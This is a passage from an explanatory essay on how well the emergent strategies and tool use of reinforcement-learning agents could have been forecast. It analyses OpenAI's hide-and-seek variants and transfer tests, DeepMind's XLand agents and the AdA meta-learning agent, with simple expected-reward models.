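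Variety also gives agents more chances to discover tools, which they do by accident when moving a box or a ramp happens to bring more reward than usual. Suppose such accidents are likely only if the ramp starts close to a fort, and one random arena in 500 starts that way. Over a million games, the seekers would get about 2,000 chances, but they might get none if the ramp always started in the same distant spot.

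*AutoDIME* measures how much this matters. Its experiments kept the rules of the corner-room game fixed and changed only how often each starting layout came up. In the baseline, the boxes and the ramp started in random places. In the other conditions a second learning program, called the teacher, placed them, and earned reward for layouts from which the players still seemed to have something to learn. The teachers differed in how they judged this:

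- Under "value disagreement", the teacher looked for layouts where two separately trained value functions predicted different rewards.
- Under "value prediction error", it looked for layouts where the predicted reward was badly wrong.
- Under "policy disagreement", it looked for layouts where an imitator of the agent chose different actions from the agent itself.

Hiders built barricades early in every condition. The later stages were much less certain:

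| How the layouts were chosen | Runs that reached ramp use | Runs that reached ramp defence |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 60% | 25% |
| Policy disagreement | 60% | 36% |
| Value disagreement | 100% | 89% |
| Value prediction error | 100% | 100% |

These percentages are rough, with as few as eight runs per condition, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 25% and 89%. A forecaster who gave ramp defence a probability of 0.9 would lose 0.50 bits per run on average with the value-disagreement teacher. With random layouts and the same rules, objects and rewards, that forecast would lose 2.53 bits, while a forecast of 0.25 would lose 0.81.

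The number of stages therefore depends on how varied the arenas are and how often agents meet a layout that makes the next discovery easy. Baker and colleagues' variants do not cleanly separate these influences, because some differ from the main game in several ways. *Visual Hide and Seek* (2019) describes more systematic experiments with a similar game. They changed features such as the hider's speed, a reward tied to its visibility, and the randomness of the map, training new agents from scratch each time to see which features led to which strategies.

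### Boundaries and locks

Small rule changes can change a strategy without ending tool use. In the earliest builds, hiders grabbed a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the arena and, as Dharna and colleagues recount, also added a penalty for going outside it. Hiders then began to wedge boxes into gaps and lock them there. Because the account describes the two changes together, we can't tell whether the penalty alone would have been enough. Hiders still used movable objects to block the seekers' view, but they now stayed behind them instead of running with them.

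*AutoDIME* extends the penalty to agents that take an object out of the arena. Hiders would therefore be penalized for dragging the ramp over the edge, and they kept it inside their barricades instead. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* describes hiders that could lock the ramp, and that either moved it into the room or pushed it far from the wall and locked it. A forecaster who knew only that ramps threaten the hiders could have predicted that they would put the ramp out of reach, but would also have needed to know about the penalty and the locks to predict where it would end up.

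### Protecting food

In Baker and colleagues' food protection game, the hiders had to keep the seekers away from food. After about 70 billion samples of experience, the hiders had learned to push the seekers into a corner and box them in during the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build one large fort around the food.

This recorded forecast of a strategy failed. Whether a forecast of the competence would have succeeded depends on its wording. "Hiders will build a barrier around whatever they are protecting" fits the main game, where they protect themselves, but is wrong here. "Hiders will use boxes to restrict where the seekers can go" fits both games, but there is no record of anyone choosing this broader wording beforehand, so its success is judged only in hindsight. It would also have done little better than a simple baseline,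 since boxes are the most obvious things in the arena for hiders to build with.

A more careful forecaster might have found the actual strategy by asking which enclosure needs the fewest boxes. Enclosing all the food takes a large fort. Enclosing a seeker takes fewer boxes, because a seeker is a small sphere that stays where the hiders leave it until the preparation phase ends, and a corner already supplies two of the walls. This reasoning is easy in hindsight, but the main game would have suggested a fort around the food, because its hiders had always built around what they wanted to protect.

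The same trick seems to have been available in the main game, where boxes around a seeker would also have blocked its view, but it is not among the six stages. Perhaps hiders that could already build a fort around themselves had little to gain from it, or perhaps they never came across it. Either way, its absence gives some reason to doubt Baker and colleagues' belief that agents in the main game will probably not get beyond six strategies.

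The food game also needed 70 billion samples of training. If a sample is one time step, that is more than twice the 31.7 billion the default model needed to reach ramp defence in the main game. Someone who checked the forecast at 30 billion might have seen a different strategy, or no successful one.

### Food that moves

Another variant gave hiders a reason to stay near food that moved around within a set area. As the researchers enlarged this area, the hiders built larger forts to enclose it, until it covered a quarter of the play area. At that size, the hiders ignored the food.

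A larger fort needs much more wall. If this variant used the main game's 18-metre square, a square food area would have a perimeter of 18 metres if it covered one-sixteenth of the space and 36 metres if it covered a quarter. The hiders would have to enclose the area before the preparation phase ended. Existing walls might form part of the perimeter, but the risk of leaving a gap rises with the size of the fort.

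A simple model shows how a gradual increase in difficulty can produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose hiders earn 1 point per step when hidden and lose 1 when seen, and that food is worth an extra $f$ points per step inside a finished fort. They succeed in closing a large fort with probability $p$ and a small one, without food, with probability $q$. An unfinished fort leaves them in view and without food. The large fort is the better choice when

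$$p(1+f)-(1-p) > q-(1-q), \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{2q}{2+f}.$$

With $q=0.9$ and $f=0.5$, the hiders should build the large fort if they can finish it more than 72% of the time. If enlarging the food area lowers their success rate from 75% to 70%, they should switch to a different strategy, even though the task is only slightly harder. These rewards and probabilities are invented, and real agents may also give up because they never learn to build a fort that large.

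It was therefore fairly safe to forecast that hiders would stop enclosing the food once its area reached *some* size. Predicting that this would happen at a quarter of the play area required knowing how well this learner could build. Someone who observed only the largest food area would have thought that hiders couldn't enclose food. The result doesn't show whether the hiders in that setting were unable to build a large fort or had no use for one.

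### Five tests outside the game

So far, "tool use" has meant what agents do in variants of one game. New agents learned each variant by playing it, so the return of tool use shows that this kind of training produces it repeatedly. It doesn't show that any agent learned a general ability to use tools that would transfer to other tasks. Baker and colleagues tested for such an ability directly by giving trained hide-and-seek agents five new tasks with similar objects and the same basic actions.

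The researchers fine-tuned the agents, continuing to train the hide-and-seek network on each new task. They compared the results with those of a network trained from scratch and a network pretrained with count-based exploration, the curiosity method from the main study.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch boxes move left or right, then report how many went each way | No advantage |
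| Lock and return | Find a box in an unfamiliar maze, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better |
| Sequential lock | Lock boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better |
| Blueprint construction | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter out of boxes around a cylinder | No advantage |

OpenAI concedes that hide-and-seek training did not drastically improve final performance or the speed of learning. The shelter result is the hardest to reconcile with a claim of general tool use. Hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games enclosing themselves with boxes, yet this gave them no advantage when they had to enclose a cylinder. Object counting matters less here because it tests memory and the tracking of moving objects, and an agent that is bad at counting could still be good with tools.

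The researchers also fine-tuned agents saved at different stages of hide-and-seek. On the two construction tasks, agents that had only learned to chase and run did about as well as those saved after forts and ramps appeared. The later agents should have done better if they had acquired a general skill with objects. Performance on the two navigation tasks, which call for memory, did improve with further hide-and-seek training.

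This comparison is more informative than the one with untrained networks. An agent from the chasing stage has already learned to move, avoid walls and interpret what it sees, and those abilities might explain any advantage over an untrained network. Baker and colleagues similarly suggested that the small gains came from reusing learned ways of representing the world, and that doing better on the remaining tests would have required reusing skills.

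### A competence or a set of habits

A forecast of tool use might mean that agents in a given environment will learn to use objects to earn reward. The game and its variants support this claim, provided the learner and the variety of arenas meet certain conditions. The forecast might also mean that training will produce an agent with a reusable ability, which it can apply to new objects and for new purposes. The transfer tests give very little support to this claim.

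A hider could build excellent forts using many habits, each tied to particular circumstances in the game. For example, when the seekers are frozen and a door is nearby, it drags a certain kind of box to the door and locks the box in place. This looks like planning with tools to an observer, but the network may have no representation of the general fact that walls enclose things. If so, it would have nothing to reuse when it needs to enclose a cylinder.

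Baker and colleagues give a somewhat different explanation. They believe that the agents' representations of their skills are entangled and therefore hard to fine-tune. OpenAI accordingly says that the agent has a "latent skill" in moving objects precisely, but cannot use it in other contexts when given only a small number of training samples. The five tests alone cannot distinguish a skill that is inseparable from the circumstances in which the agent learned it from a set of narrow habits, because either would lead to poor transfer.

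Later work on other networks makes entanglement more plausible. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared small neural networks that each draw a single picture. One network, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, an open-ended experiment in evolving images. Another was trained to draw the same skull with stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts a network in small steps meant to reduce its error. Although the images matched, the networks' internal workings were very different.

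The conventionally trained network split what should have been one concept into disconnected pieces, which Kumar and colleagues call fracture. Features that should have been independent also affected one another, which they call entanglement. In their example, the neurons that change a person's hair colour in an image might also change the leaves in the background. The evolved networks largely avoided both problems. A hide-and-seek agent with these problems might have one way of enclosing space at doorways and another on open floors, each mixed up with habits of running and hiding.

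The experiment shows that we cannot infer from good behaviour that a network contains a single reusable concept, but it doesn't show what the hide-and-seek network contains. A network that draws one skull is far simpler, and it was trained towards a single fixed objective. Kumar and colleagues think fracture and entanglement are most likely in that setting, though they also expect them in other settings and with training methods other than gradient descent. Hide-and-seek combined gradient descent with opponents that kept changing, so we cannot clearly predict from the skull experiment which kind of representation it should produce.

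Fine-tuning might also have destroyed the skill before it could help. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024), Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues studied a simulated robot that had to complete four jobs in a row: hammer in a nail, push an object, remove a bolt from a wall, and push an object around a wall. Their pretrained agent could already do the last two. With ordinary fine-tuning, it did no better than an agent trained from scratch, because it forgot the later jobs while learning the earlier ones. When the researchers also trained it to keep imitating its old behaviour in situations from its earlier training, it completed all four jobs 80% of the time.

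Someone who saw only the ordinary fine-tuning would have concluded that the robot had no useful skills to transfer. Comparing hide-and-seek agents from different stages doesn't rule out the same mistake. If fine-tuning erased what later agents had learned about boxes, they would look like agents that had never touched one.

The cases differ, though, because the robot forgot skills it had no chance to use until late in the task. In shelter construction the agent can handle boxes from the start, so it has less time to forget how. It could still lose the habit of building if its first attempts earned nothing. Repeating the five tests with the methods that Wołczyk and colleagues used to preserve old skills would help settle this. If agents from the fort-building stages then did clearly better than agents from the chasing stage, they must have had something general to preserve. If they still did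 no better, the case that they had learned a set of habits would be much stronger.

Testing the agents on the new tasks without any training would not be fair either. A hide-and-seek agent has learned to pursue one goal. It might be able to build around a cylinder but have no way to know, from seeing the cylinder, that it should now do so.

The distinction affects what forecasters can infer about a finished agent. Suppose an evaluator correctly predicts that hide-and-seek will lead to tool use, and then tests whether the agent can build a shelter in a separate task. Judging by Baker and colleagues' results, the agent would probably do no better than one without hide-and-seek training, although it builds forts in almost every game. Watching an agent build forts in the game is therefore not enough reason to assume that it can do the same elsewhere. But the evaluator's prediction would still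 be correct, and the agent could still be harmful in the arena where it trained.

OpenAI also forecast from these results that as environments become more diverse and agents have to use their skills in more contexts, the skills should generalise better and the transfer tests should show larger gains. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a habit tied to one arena does little for an agent that faces thousands. But the forecast does not specify how much diversity would be enough, so one disappointing result would not refute it.

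## XLand: experimentation and improvised tools in unfamiliar tasks

OpenAI expected agents' skills to transfer better as their training became more varied. DeepMind provided a partial test of this in 2021 with XLand, a simulated three-dimensional environment that generates millions of tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) describes how agents were trained there and then given tasks excluded from training. In some of these tasks the agents seemed to experiment, and in one an agent improvised a ramp. The paper records no forecast of either behaviour, but a forecaster could have predicted some of this behaviour from the rewards and some from the design of the agent's network.

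### Worlds, goals and co-players

An XLand task combines a world, one or two other players (co-players), and a goal for each player. A program builds the world from tiles, such as floors at different heights and connecting ramps, and scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs around it. Players can pick up and carry these objects, and each player has one gadget. A freeze gadget holds an object still for five seconds, while a tagging gadget removes an object or player for three seconds and then returns it to its starting place.

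Goals are built from simple statements about the world, called predicates, each of which is either true or false at any moment. There are four relations: being near something, being on a floor, seeing something and holding something. Applied to the players, the coloured objects and the coloured floors, they give 212 predicates. A goal can join several predicates with "and" to form an option, and can offer several options joined by "or". For example:

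$$\underbrace{(\text{hold purple sphere}) \wedge (\text{near yellow sphere})}_{\text{option 1}}\ \vee\ \underbrace{(\text{black cube on orange floor})}_{\text{option 2}}$$

An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of simulated time. The agent earns 1 point for each step on which its goal is true. It receives its own goal and an image of what is in front of it, but not the other players' goals or its own reward. The reward only guides training, so during play the agent has to judge from the images whether it has succeeded.

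Stooke and colleagues calculate that there are more than $10^{18}$ possible goals with three options of three predicates each, and more than $10^{16}$ possible layouts for a world of nine by nine tiles. The generator never produces a world in which an agent needs a ramp that isn't there, or one with a pit that an agent cannot leave.

### Filtering the tasks

Most randomly generated tasks are useless for training a particular agent, because it either fails every time or succeeds without trying. Dynamic task generation filters them out. The agent plays each candidate task ten times, and so does a control policy that acts at random. The task enters training only if it meets three conditions:

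- The agent rarely gets a high score.
- The agent usually does clearly better than the control policy.
- The control policy does badly.

Each condition depends on numerical thresholds, such as what counts as a high score. The best thresholds may change as the agent improves, so the researchers trained a population of agents, each with its own thresholds. They periodically replaced a weaker agent with a copy of a stronger one and slightly altered the copy's thresholds.

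The researchers repeated the process for five generations. Each later generation began with untrained networks, which spent their first four billion steps partly imitating the best agent of the previous generation. That agent also became a co-player for its successors.

The first two generations trained with a reward called self reward-play. An agent earned a point for meeting its goal, then another for undoing what it had done, then another for meeting the goal again. If $r_t$ is the ordinary reward at step $t$, the self reward-play reward is $|r_t - r_{t-1}|$. This pushed agents to find out how to change things. The last three generations trained with the ordinary reward. DeepMind's summary of the project, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), reports that each agent in the fifth generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks.

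### How well the agents did

Stooke and colleagues tested the final agent on 11,746 tasks whose worlds and games had not appeared in training. It earned some reward on 95% of them. The researchers examined the rest and found that a person could not have solved them either. Most required a co-player to hold an object or stand on a certain floor, and the agent had no way to make that happen. In one task, a rare fault in the simulator had put the object out of reach.

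This measure, called participation, is lenient because one point out of a possible 900 is enough. A stricter measure compares the agent's score on each game with the best score that a mixture of trained agents could achieve. The final agent's median was 112% of that benchmark, and it reached at least 82% on nine games out of ten.

The researchers also made 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, and kept them out of training. The agent earned some reward on 36 of them. They then fine-tuned it on a selection of these tasks for 100 million steps each, which took about half an hour. Its average score rose from 39% to 77% of the 900-point ceiling. Agents trained from scratch for the same time reached about 9% and earned nothing on most tasks.

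These gains are far larger than any OpenAI saw when fine-tuning its hide-and-seek agents, and they fit OpenAI's forecast about diversity. But XLand also differed from hide-and-seek in its network, training method and changing goals, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to diversity. The handmade tasks used XLand's own physics, controls and predicates, so the results give little evidence of how the agent would do in a different simulator.

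### The three-cube puzzle

The clearest example of apparent experimentation comes from a hand-designed task in a large open room with three cubes. The agent must put the black and yellow cubes each within a metre of the purple one, while keeping black and yellow more than a metre apart. The simplest solution is a row with purple in the middle.

The agent starts by bringing all three cubes together, which leaves the black and yellow ones too close to each other. About ten seconds in, it turns to look at the cubes and then moves them again. It repeats this for several dozen seconds. At about 50 seconds it reaches an arrangement that meets the goal, looks at the cubes once more, and stops moving them.

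The puzzle has three predicates, each true or false, and only one of the eight combinations earns reward. An agent that could flip the predicates at random would soon succeed, but this agent has to move cubes around a large floor, and only a tiny fraction of the cubes' possible positions produce the right combination.

Stooke and colleagues suggest that when the agent cannot work out a solution in advance, its general fallback is to play with the objects and check by eye whether it has succeeded. They call this experimentation and describe it as a potential consequence of open-ended learning. This description is only a label, since they offered it after seeing the behaviour.

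### What the reward favours

A forecaster who had read the rules could still have predicted part of this behaviour. The agent earns a point for every step on which the goal holds, so once the goal is met, it should keep the world as it is. Because it cannot see its reward, it has to judge from what it sees whether the goal is met. If the goal looks unmet, keeping the world as it is earns nothing, so the agent might as well try something else.

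A simple model shows how confident the agent needs to be before it stops. Suppose that 70 seconds, or 525 steps, remain, and the agent thinks there is a probability $p$ that the cubes already meet the goal. If it leaves them alone, it can expect $525p$ points. Rearranging them takes 75 steps, earns nothing meanwhile, and works one time in five. If it fails, the agent can try again until time runs out. The expected score from rearranging is

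$$\sum_{n=1}^{6} 0.2 \times 0.8^{\,n-1} \times (525-75n) \approx 229 \text{ points},$$

so the agent should leave the cubes alone if $p$ is above about 0.44. The researchers also used a discount of 0.99, which means that each step of reward counts for 1% less than the one before it. Points that come only after more rearranging are then worth much less, and the threshold falls to about 0.15. The success rate and the time per attempt are invented, and the model assumes that the agent will recognise success when it comes. Within those limits, training should favour an agent that keeps moving objects while the goal looks clearly unmet and stops as soon as it has fair grounds to think it has succeeded.

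Two other handmade tasks fit this derivation. In one, the agent must keep a sphere from rolling to the bottom of a slope without holding it. The fifth-generation agent often traps the sphere between its body and a wall, then earns reward for the rest of the episode without moving. In hide-and-seek, the fourth-generation agent looks for its opponent and stands still once it has the opponent in view, while the fifth-generation agent keeps following. Standing still is a poor way to follow a moving opponent, but we would expect it from an agent that has learned to stop when it is being rewarded.

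Self reward-play rewards agents for undoing their own success, so they should reach many goals but not hold on to them. After the second generation, the best agent earned some reward on 91% of the test tasks, but its tenth-percentile score was only 23% of the benchmark. When the third generation switched to the ordinary reward, its agents quickly did better.

The derivation requires an agent that can recognise success, and there is direct evidence that this one could. Stooke and colleagues recorded the network's internal activity and sorted it into clusters of similar states. From the cluster alone, they could tell with at least 80% accuracy whether the agent was currently earning reward, where guessing would give 50%. The agent's inputs did not include its reward, so the network must have computed this from the images and the goal.

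The network's design makes this less surprising. During training, one part of the network had to predict whether each predicate in the goal was currently true, and the simulator supplied the right answers. *How DeepMind's generally capable agents were trained*, a LessWrong post, objects that this "feels like cheating" and would be impossible if goals could be expressed in a much richer language. Anyone who had read about this part of the network could have forecast with great confidence that the agents would recognize success, but they would have been forecasting a skill that the researchers had chosen to teach.

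We can't tell from the reward or the network design how the agent picks its next arrangement. It might notice that black and yellow are too close and separate them, or it might shuffle the cubes until an arrangement happens to work. Both would earn reward and look much alike on video, but only the first uses a failed attempt to improve the next one, which is what people usually mean by experimenting. The agent also had little to find out, since it knew its goal and the physics never changed. The later agent AdA faced hidden rules and repeated trials, so it could learn much more from a failed attempt.

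The derivation would need to change for XLand-MiniGrid, a 2D grid version of XLand that researchers still use. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that XLand-MiniGrid agents receive neither the goal nor the rules, and that they earn a single reward at the end of an episode if they have met the goal. They therefore can't compare what they see with a stated goal, and they have no ongoing reward to protect.

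### The same tasks with nothing learned

The incentive to leave things alone can also prevent learning. An untrained agent cannot tell whether it is earning reward, and any change it makes might reduce its reward from 1 to 0. Stooke and colleagues say the ordinary reward therefore discourages agents from interacting with the world, so the researchers began with self reward-play.

The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to test how much each mattered. With the full method, agents starting from scratch earned some reward on 84% of the test tasks after 16 billion steps. Removing either dynamic task generation or self reward-play made them much worse. With both removed, the agents learned no meaningful policy.

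Further experiments used a set-up like the third generation's, in which agents began by imitating an agent that had already learned to change its surroundings. The measure was the score at the tenth percentile. Training without the evolving population reduced the best agent's performance by about 20%, and replacing the goal-handling part of the network with a simpler design reduced it by roughly another 30%. Removing dynamic task generation alone reduced it by about 65%.

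All these experiments used the same space of possible worlds and goals. As in hide-and-seek, a forecast based only on the environment would therefore have missed the effect of the training method. In XLand, that effect could be large enough to keep agents from learning anything useful.

The learning method matters just as much in XLand-MiniGrid. *CODE-SHARP* (2026) introduces a method that builds a repertoire of skills, each defined by a small program that issues rewards. It compares this method with two earlier ones in a three-room world. The goals were to pick up each of 18 objects and unlock two doors, and some objects required several steps of preparation. The median success rate was 79.2% for the new method, against 29.7% and 2.2% for the others.

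The filter also complicates forecasting because it changes what agents practise. Stooke and colleagues found that, from the third generation onwards, it selected stronger opponents, more competitive games and goals with fewer options, although nobody had programmed it to favour any of these. A forecaster who assumed that agents would train on a random sample of XLand tasks would therefore have been wrong about the task distribution.

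### Changing options in the middle of a task

In another case study, the agent can meet its goal in three ways, one of which is to put a black pyramid on an orange floor. It can see both the pyramid and the floor, so it picks up the pyramid and looks for a way to the floor. About two and a half seconds into the episode, it sees a yellow sphere. Putting the pyramid near a yellow sphere would also meet the goal and now looks easier, so the agent takes the pyramid there instead.

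The researchers built much of the agent's apparently general ability to weigh alternatives into its network, so training alone did not produce it. A module in the network separately estimates how much reward the agent would get by pursuing each option, and shifts the agent towards an option if the estimate for it exceeds the estimate for the whole goal. When the sphere came into view, the estimate for the sphere option jumped. *How DeepMind's generally capable agents were trained* points out that this design makes the switch much less impressive.

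A forecaster who knew the design could have predicted that the agent would switch options when a better one appeared. Training still had to make the agent's estimates accurate enough to be useful, which was not guaranteed. But because the switching mechanism was built in, option switching is weak evidence that open-ended training produces this competence on its own.

A related experiment shows more clearly how reliable the ability is. In 500 simple tasks, the researchers changed the agent's goal partway through an episode, although goals had never changed during training. The agent did almost exactly as well as one whose memory they had wiped when the goal changed, so the old goal did not interfere. They think the network's design may again be responsible, because the part that stores what the agent has seen never receives the goal.

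### A thrown slab becomes a ramp

In the most striking case, the agent's goal is to get near a purple pyramid on a raised floor with no ramp, in a world that the generator could not have produced. The agent first moves around the raised block, as if looking for a ramp, then starts throwing objects about. After roughly five seconds, a slab lands with one end resting on the upper floor, and the agent freezes it there with its gadget. A moment later, the agent sees both the pyramid and the sloping slab, and its estimate of future reward rises steeply. It then walks up the slab and reaches the pyramid.

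Someone forecasting from the training rewards would not have predicted that agents would build ramps, because the training worlds always had the necessary ramps and no goal mentioned a slab. They could have made the more modest forecast that agents might well move objects around when nothing else worked, because the agents had spent two generations earning reward for changing things and had then learned to keep going until the goal looked met.

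Stooke and colleagues offer two readings, one of which is much the same as this explanation. In the first, the agent throws objects to look for a ramp hidden underneath them. In the second, it habitually stirs up its surroundings when it doesn't know what to do, and the slab landed well by chance. The timing supports the second reading, at least for the throw. If the agent had planned to build a ramp, we would expect its estimate of future reward to start rising when it picked up the slab or when the slab landed. Instead, the estimate jumped after the slab was frozen in place and looked like a ramp.

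Stirring doesn't explain the freezing as easily, because freezing keeps an object still. But freezing could be a separate habit. Spheres in XLand roll away, so the agent may have learned to freeze moving objects. Training had certainly taught it to walk up slopes towards a goal. An agent that threw things when stuck, froze things that moved and climbed anything that looked like a ramp could have produced the whole sequence without representing the idea of building a ramp.

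A single video can't settle this, partly because we don't know how many attempts were recorded. If the agent succeeded in only 5% of its attempts and the researchers recorded 20, they would have a 64% chance of capturing at least one success, and the video of it would look just as clever. DeepMind published further clips in which the same agents use objects to reach the pyramid in different ways. These make a fluke less likely, but they don't give a success rate. In the same summary, DeepMind acknowledges that the behaviours "often appear to be accidental" but maintains that they occur consistently.

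The researchers could compare how often the agent freezes slabs that have landed in a useful position with how often it freezes slabs that have landed flat on the floor. If the two rates were similar, the freezing would be a habit. They could also run a control agent that threw objects at random and climbed anything it could. If the trained agent reached the pyramid no more often than this control, there would be no reason to call its behaviour tool use.

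The handmade tasks give some idea of how far the ability extends. The agent earned reward on only one of the three labelled as tool use. It also failed when it needed several ramps to climb through several floors. In a task where a wide gap separated it from an object, it fell into the gap and could not get out. Stooke and colleagues suggest that agents behave as if they cannot get trapped because training never included anywhere that could trap them. A forecaster who knew about this restriction on training could have predicted that failure more confidently than the agent's use of an improvised ramp.

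*How DeepMind's generally capable agents were trained* includes a forecast about these failures. Its author strongly suspected that agents would easily learn such tasks if some of their training worlds required them to build a ramp. Adding such worlds to the training would test this. If the forecast is right, the improvised ramp marks the limit of what agents could learn from this training distribution, and a small change to the distribution would extend that limit considerably.

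### Avoiding conflict, and a game of Chicken

The agent's apparent experimentation did not extend to other players. In one task, it had to lead a co-player to a particular floor. The co-player always followed the agent, so the agent only had to walk there, but it could discover this only by trying things and watching how the co-player reacted. It did not do this, though it learned to lead the co-player reliably after half an hour of fine-tuning. A forecast that XLand agents would experiment with objects would therefore have been more accurate than a forecast that they would experiment in general.

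Stooke and colleagues did hypothesise that, as training went on, agents might learn to avoid conflict with other players when they had another way to reach their goal. They tested this with a simple game. One player can reach its goal by putting either a purple or a yellow sphere on an orange floor, while the other needs the yellow sphere on a grey floor. Both spheres are equally far away, so the first player can take the purple one without travelling further and leave the yellow one for the other player.

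The researchers took 13 checkpoints from the final generation, saved 10 billion steps apart, and played each one against itself and every other, with 1,000 episodes for each of the 169 pairings. When checkpoints played against copies of themselves, the later ones avoided conflict more often. An early checkpoint kept choosing the contested sphere and scored lower the more experienced its opponent was. The checkpoints had never trained against one another, so any change must have come from what the agents learned in other tasks.

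This hypothesis is the closest thing to a recorded forecast in the XLand work. It specifies a behaviour and the direction in which it should change, but not the size of the change, and the data could have contradicted it. It was published in the same paper as the result, so the only evidence that it came first is the order of presentation. It was also fairly easy to derive. If an agent has any chance of losing a fight over the yellow sphere, the purple one is the better choice, and the filter had been giving agents stronger opponents.

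The test included a large number of episodes, but the researchers ran all of them in one world, with the same two spheres in the same places. If agents had gradually come to prefer purple objects, or the side of the room where the purple sphere lay, the results would look like conflict avoidance. Swapping the colours in half of the episodes would have exposed such a preference. So would using a co-player that stood still, because an agent avoiding conflict would then have no reason to prefer either sphere.

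A second experiment varied the surroundings properly, with 1,000 different worlds for each pairing of agents. It adapted Chicken, a standard game in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate. A player who dominates a cooperative opponent gets 2, and the opponent gets 1. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both try to dominate, neither gets anything. With more training, agents cooperated more often with copies of themselves. They were more inclined to dominate saved versions of the agent from very early in training. Stooke and colleagues suggest that weak players are harder to cooperate with because cooperation requires two capable players.

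The XLand version of Chicken changes the incentives. A player in XLand can earn at most 1 point per step, so the researchers could not reward domination with 2 points. Instead, they gave the dominating player two ways to earn the same point. An agent therefore lost no reward by cooperating as long as it could bring about the cooperative option, which remained available whatever the other player did. A forecaster who studied these rules would have expected capable agents to cooperate more than in ordinary Chicken, without assuming that training had made them more cooperative in general.

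## AdA: why hidden rules and repeated trials produce experimentation

Unlike the original XLand agents, DeepMind's next agent, AdA (short for Adaptive Agent), had to work out hidden rules and got several attempts at each task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) reports that AdA learned to try out combinations of objects, remember what happened, and do better on the next attempt. A forecaster had firmer grounds for predicting this behavior than box surfing or the improvised ramp, because DeepMind researchers had already published a theory of why such training produces agents that experiment.

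### Hidden rules and repeated attempts

AdA trained in an extended version of XLand whose tasks include production rules. Each rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube. When the condition holds, the objects named in it disappear and new ones may appear. A goal might be to hold a black cube in a world that contains none, so the agent has to make one.

For each task, the generator builds a chain of one to four rules that leads to the objects in the goal, and adds up to ten objects that play no part in the chain. It also adds dead-end rules, which can use up something the agent needs and produce nothing useful. Bauer and colleagues included these to discourage agents from triggering rules indiscriminately. The generator then hides some of the information about the rules. For example, the agent may be told only that a rule exists, or which objects it involves but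 not what to do with them.

A trial is a single attempt at a task and lasts 10 to 40 seconds. During training, AdA got one to six trials at each task. The world reset after each trial, but the agent kept its memory until it moved on to another task. Unlike the original XLand agents, AdA also observes its own reward and the number of trials remaining.

This is meta-reinforcement learning, which is reinforcement learning over many tasks that teaches an agent to learn within each new one. Training adjusts the network's weights slowly, over billions of steps. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the agent can adapt to a new task only by using what is in its memory. AdA's memory is a Transformer, the type of network behind large language models, which retrieves relevant information from stored records of earlier moments. It covers the last 1,800 steps, enough for six of the longest trials.

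The researchers also needed a way to find useful tasks among 25 billion. Their best method keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks on which the agent predicts its own reward least accurately, and replaces these tasks as the agent improves. It counts only errors in the last trial, because a large error in an earlier trial may just mean that the agent is still exploring.

### When an experiment is worth its cost

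Suppose that in each trial of a task, an agent can either take a safe option worth 0.6 points or combine objects in one of two ways. One combination earns 1 point and the other earns nothing. Either is equally likely to be the rewarded one, and it stays the same in every trial.

An agent that gambles in the first trial earns 0.5 points on average. It then knows which combination is right, whether or not its guess was correct, and can earn 1 point in each of the remaining trials. Over $k$ trials it expects

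$$0.5 + (k-1) \quad\text{against}\quad 0.6k \text{ for the safe option.}$$

| Trials | Safe option | Gambling first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 5.5 |

The agent should take the safe option if it has only one trial and experiment if it has two or more. Experimenting still lowers its score in the first trial by 0.1 points on average, but the information it gains is worth 0.4 points in every later trial.

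This conclusion depends on several assumptions. The agent must remember the result, or it would guess afresh every time and earn only $0.5k$. The right combination must stay the same. The world must reset after a mistake, because if a wrong guess ruined all the remaining trials, gambling would again earn $0.5k$ on average and would never be worthwhile. The agent must also be able to carry out the combination it chooses and see whether it worked.

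When there are more possible combinations, an agent needs more trials before experimenting earns more than playing safe. With four equally likely combinations, trying them until one works and then repeating it earns 1.5 points on average over three trials, less than the 1.8 from playing safe. Over four trials it earns 2.5 points, slightly more than the 2.4 from playing safe. To forecast whether an agent will experiment, we therefore need to know roughly how many trials it gets, how much there is to find out, and what it could earn by playing safe.

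### From the example to a general theory

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why training should push agents towards this kind of calculation without anyone programming it. Let $\theta$ stand for the hidden facts of a task, such as which combination works. Training draws a task with probability $P(\theta)$ and rewards the agent's policy $\pi$ for what it earns, so over many tasks it favours policies with a high value of

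$$J(\pi)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_1+r_2+\dots+r_T \,\big|\, \theta,\pi\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The agent never observes $\theta$. It has only its history $h$ of observations, actions and rewards, and must use the same policy for every task that could have produced that history. The policy that earns the most on average therefore acts as if it had started with the probabilities $P(\theta)$ and updated them by Bayes' rule after each observation. This is the Bayes-optimal policy for those tasks.

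The value of information comes from looking ahead. Under the Bayes-optimal policy, the value of taking action $a$ after history $h$ is

$$Q(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[r+\max_{a'}Q(h',a')\,\Big|\,h,a\Big],$$

where $h'$ is the history extended by whatever the action reveals. If an action tells the agent which combination works, it raises the value of the best choice at the next step. Nobody has to add a bonus for novelty, as Baker and colleagues did. The agent looks for information only when it expects to use it, and ignores facts that have no bearing on its reward.

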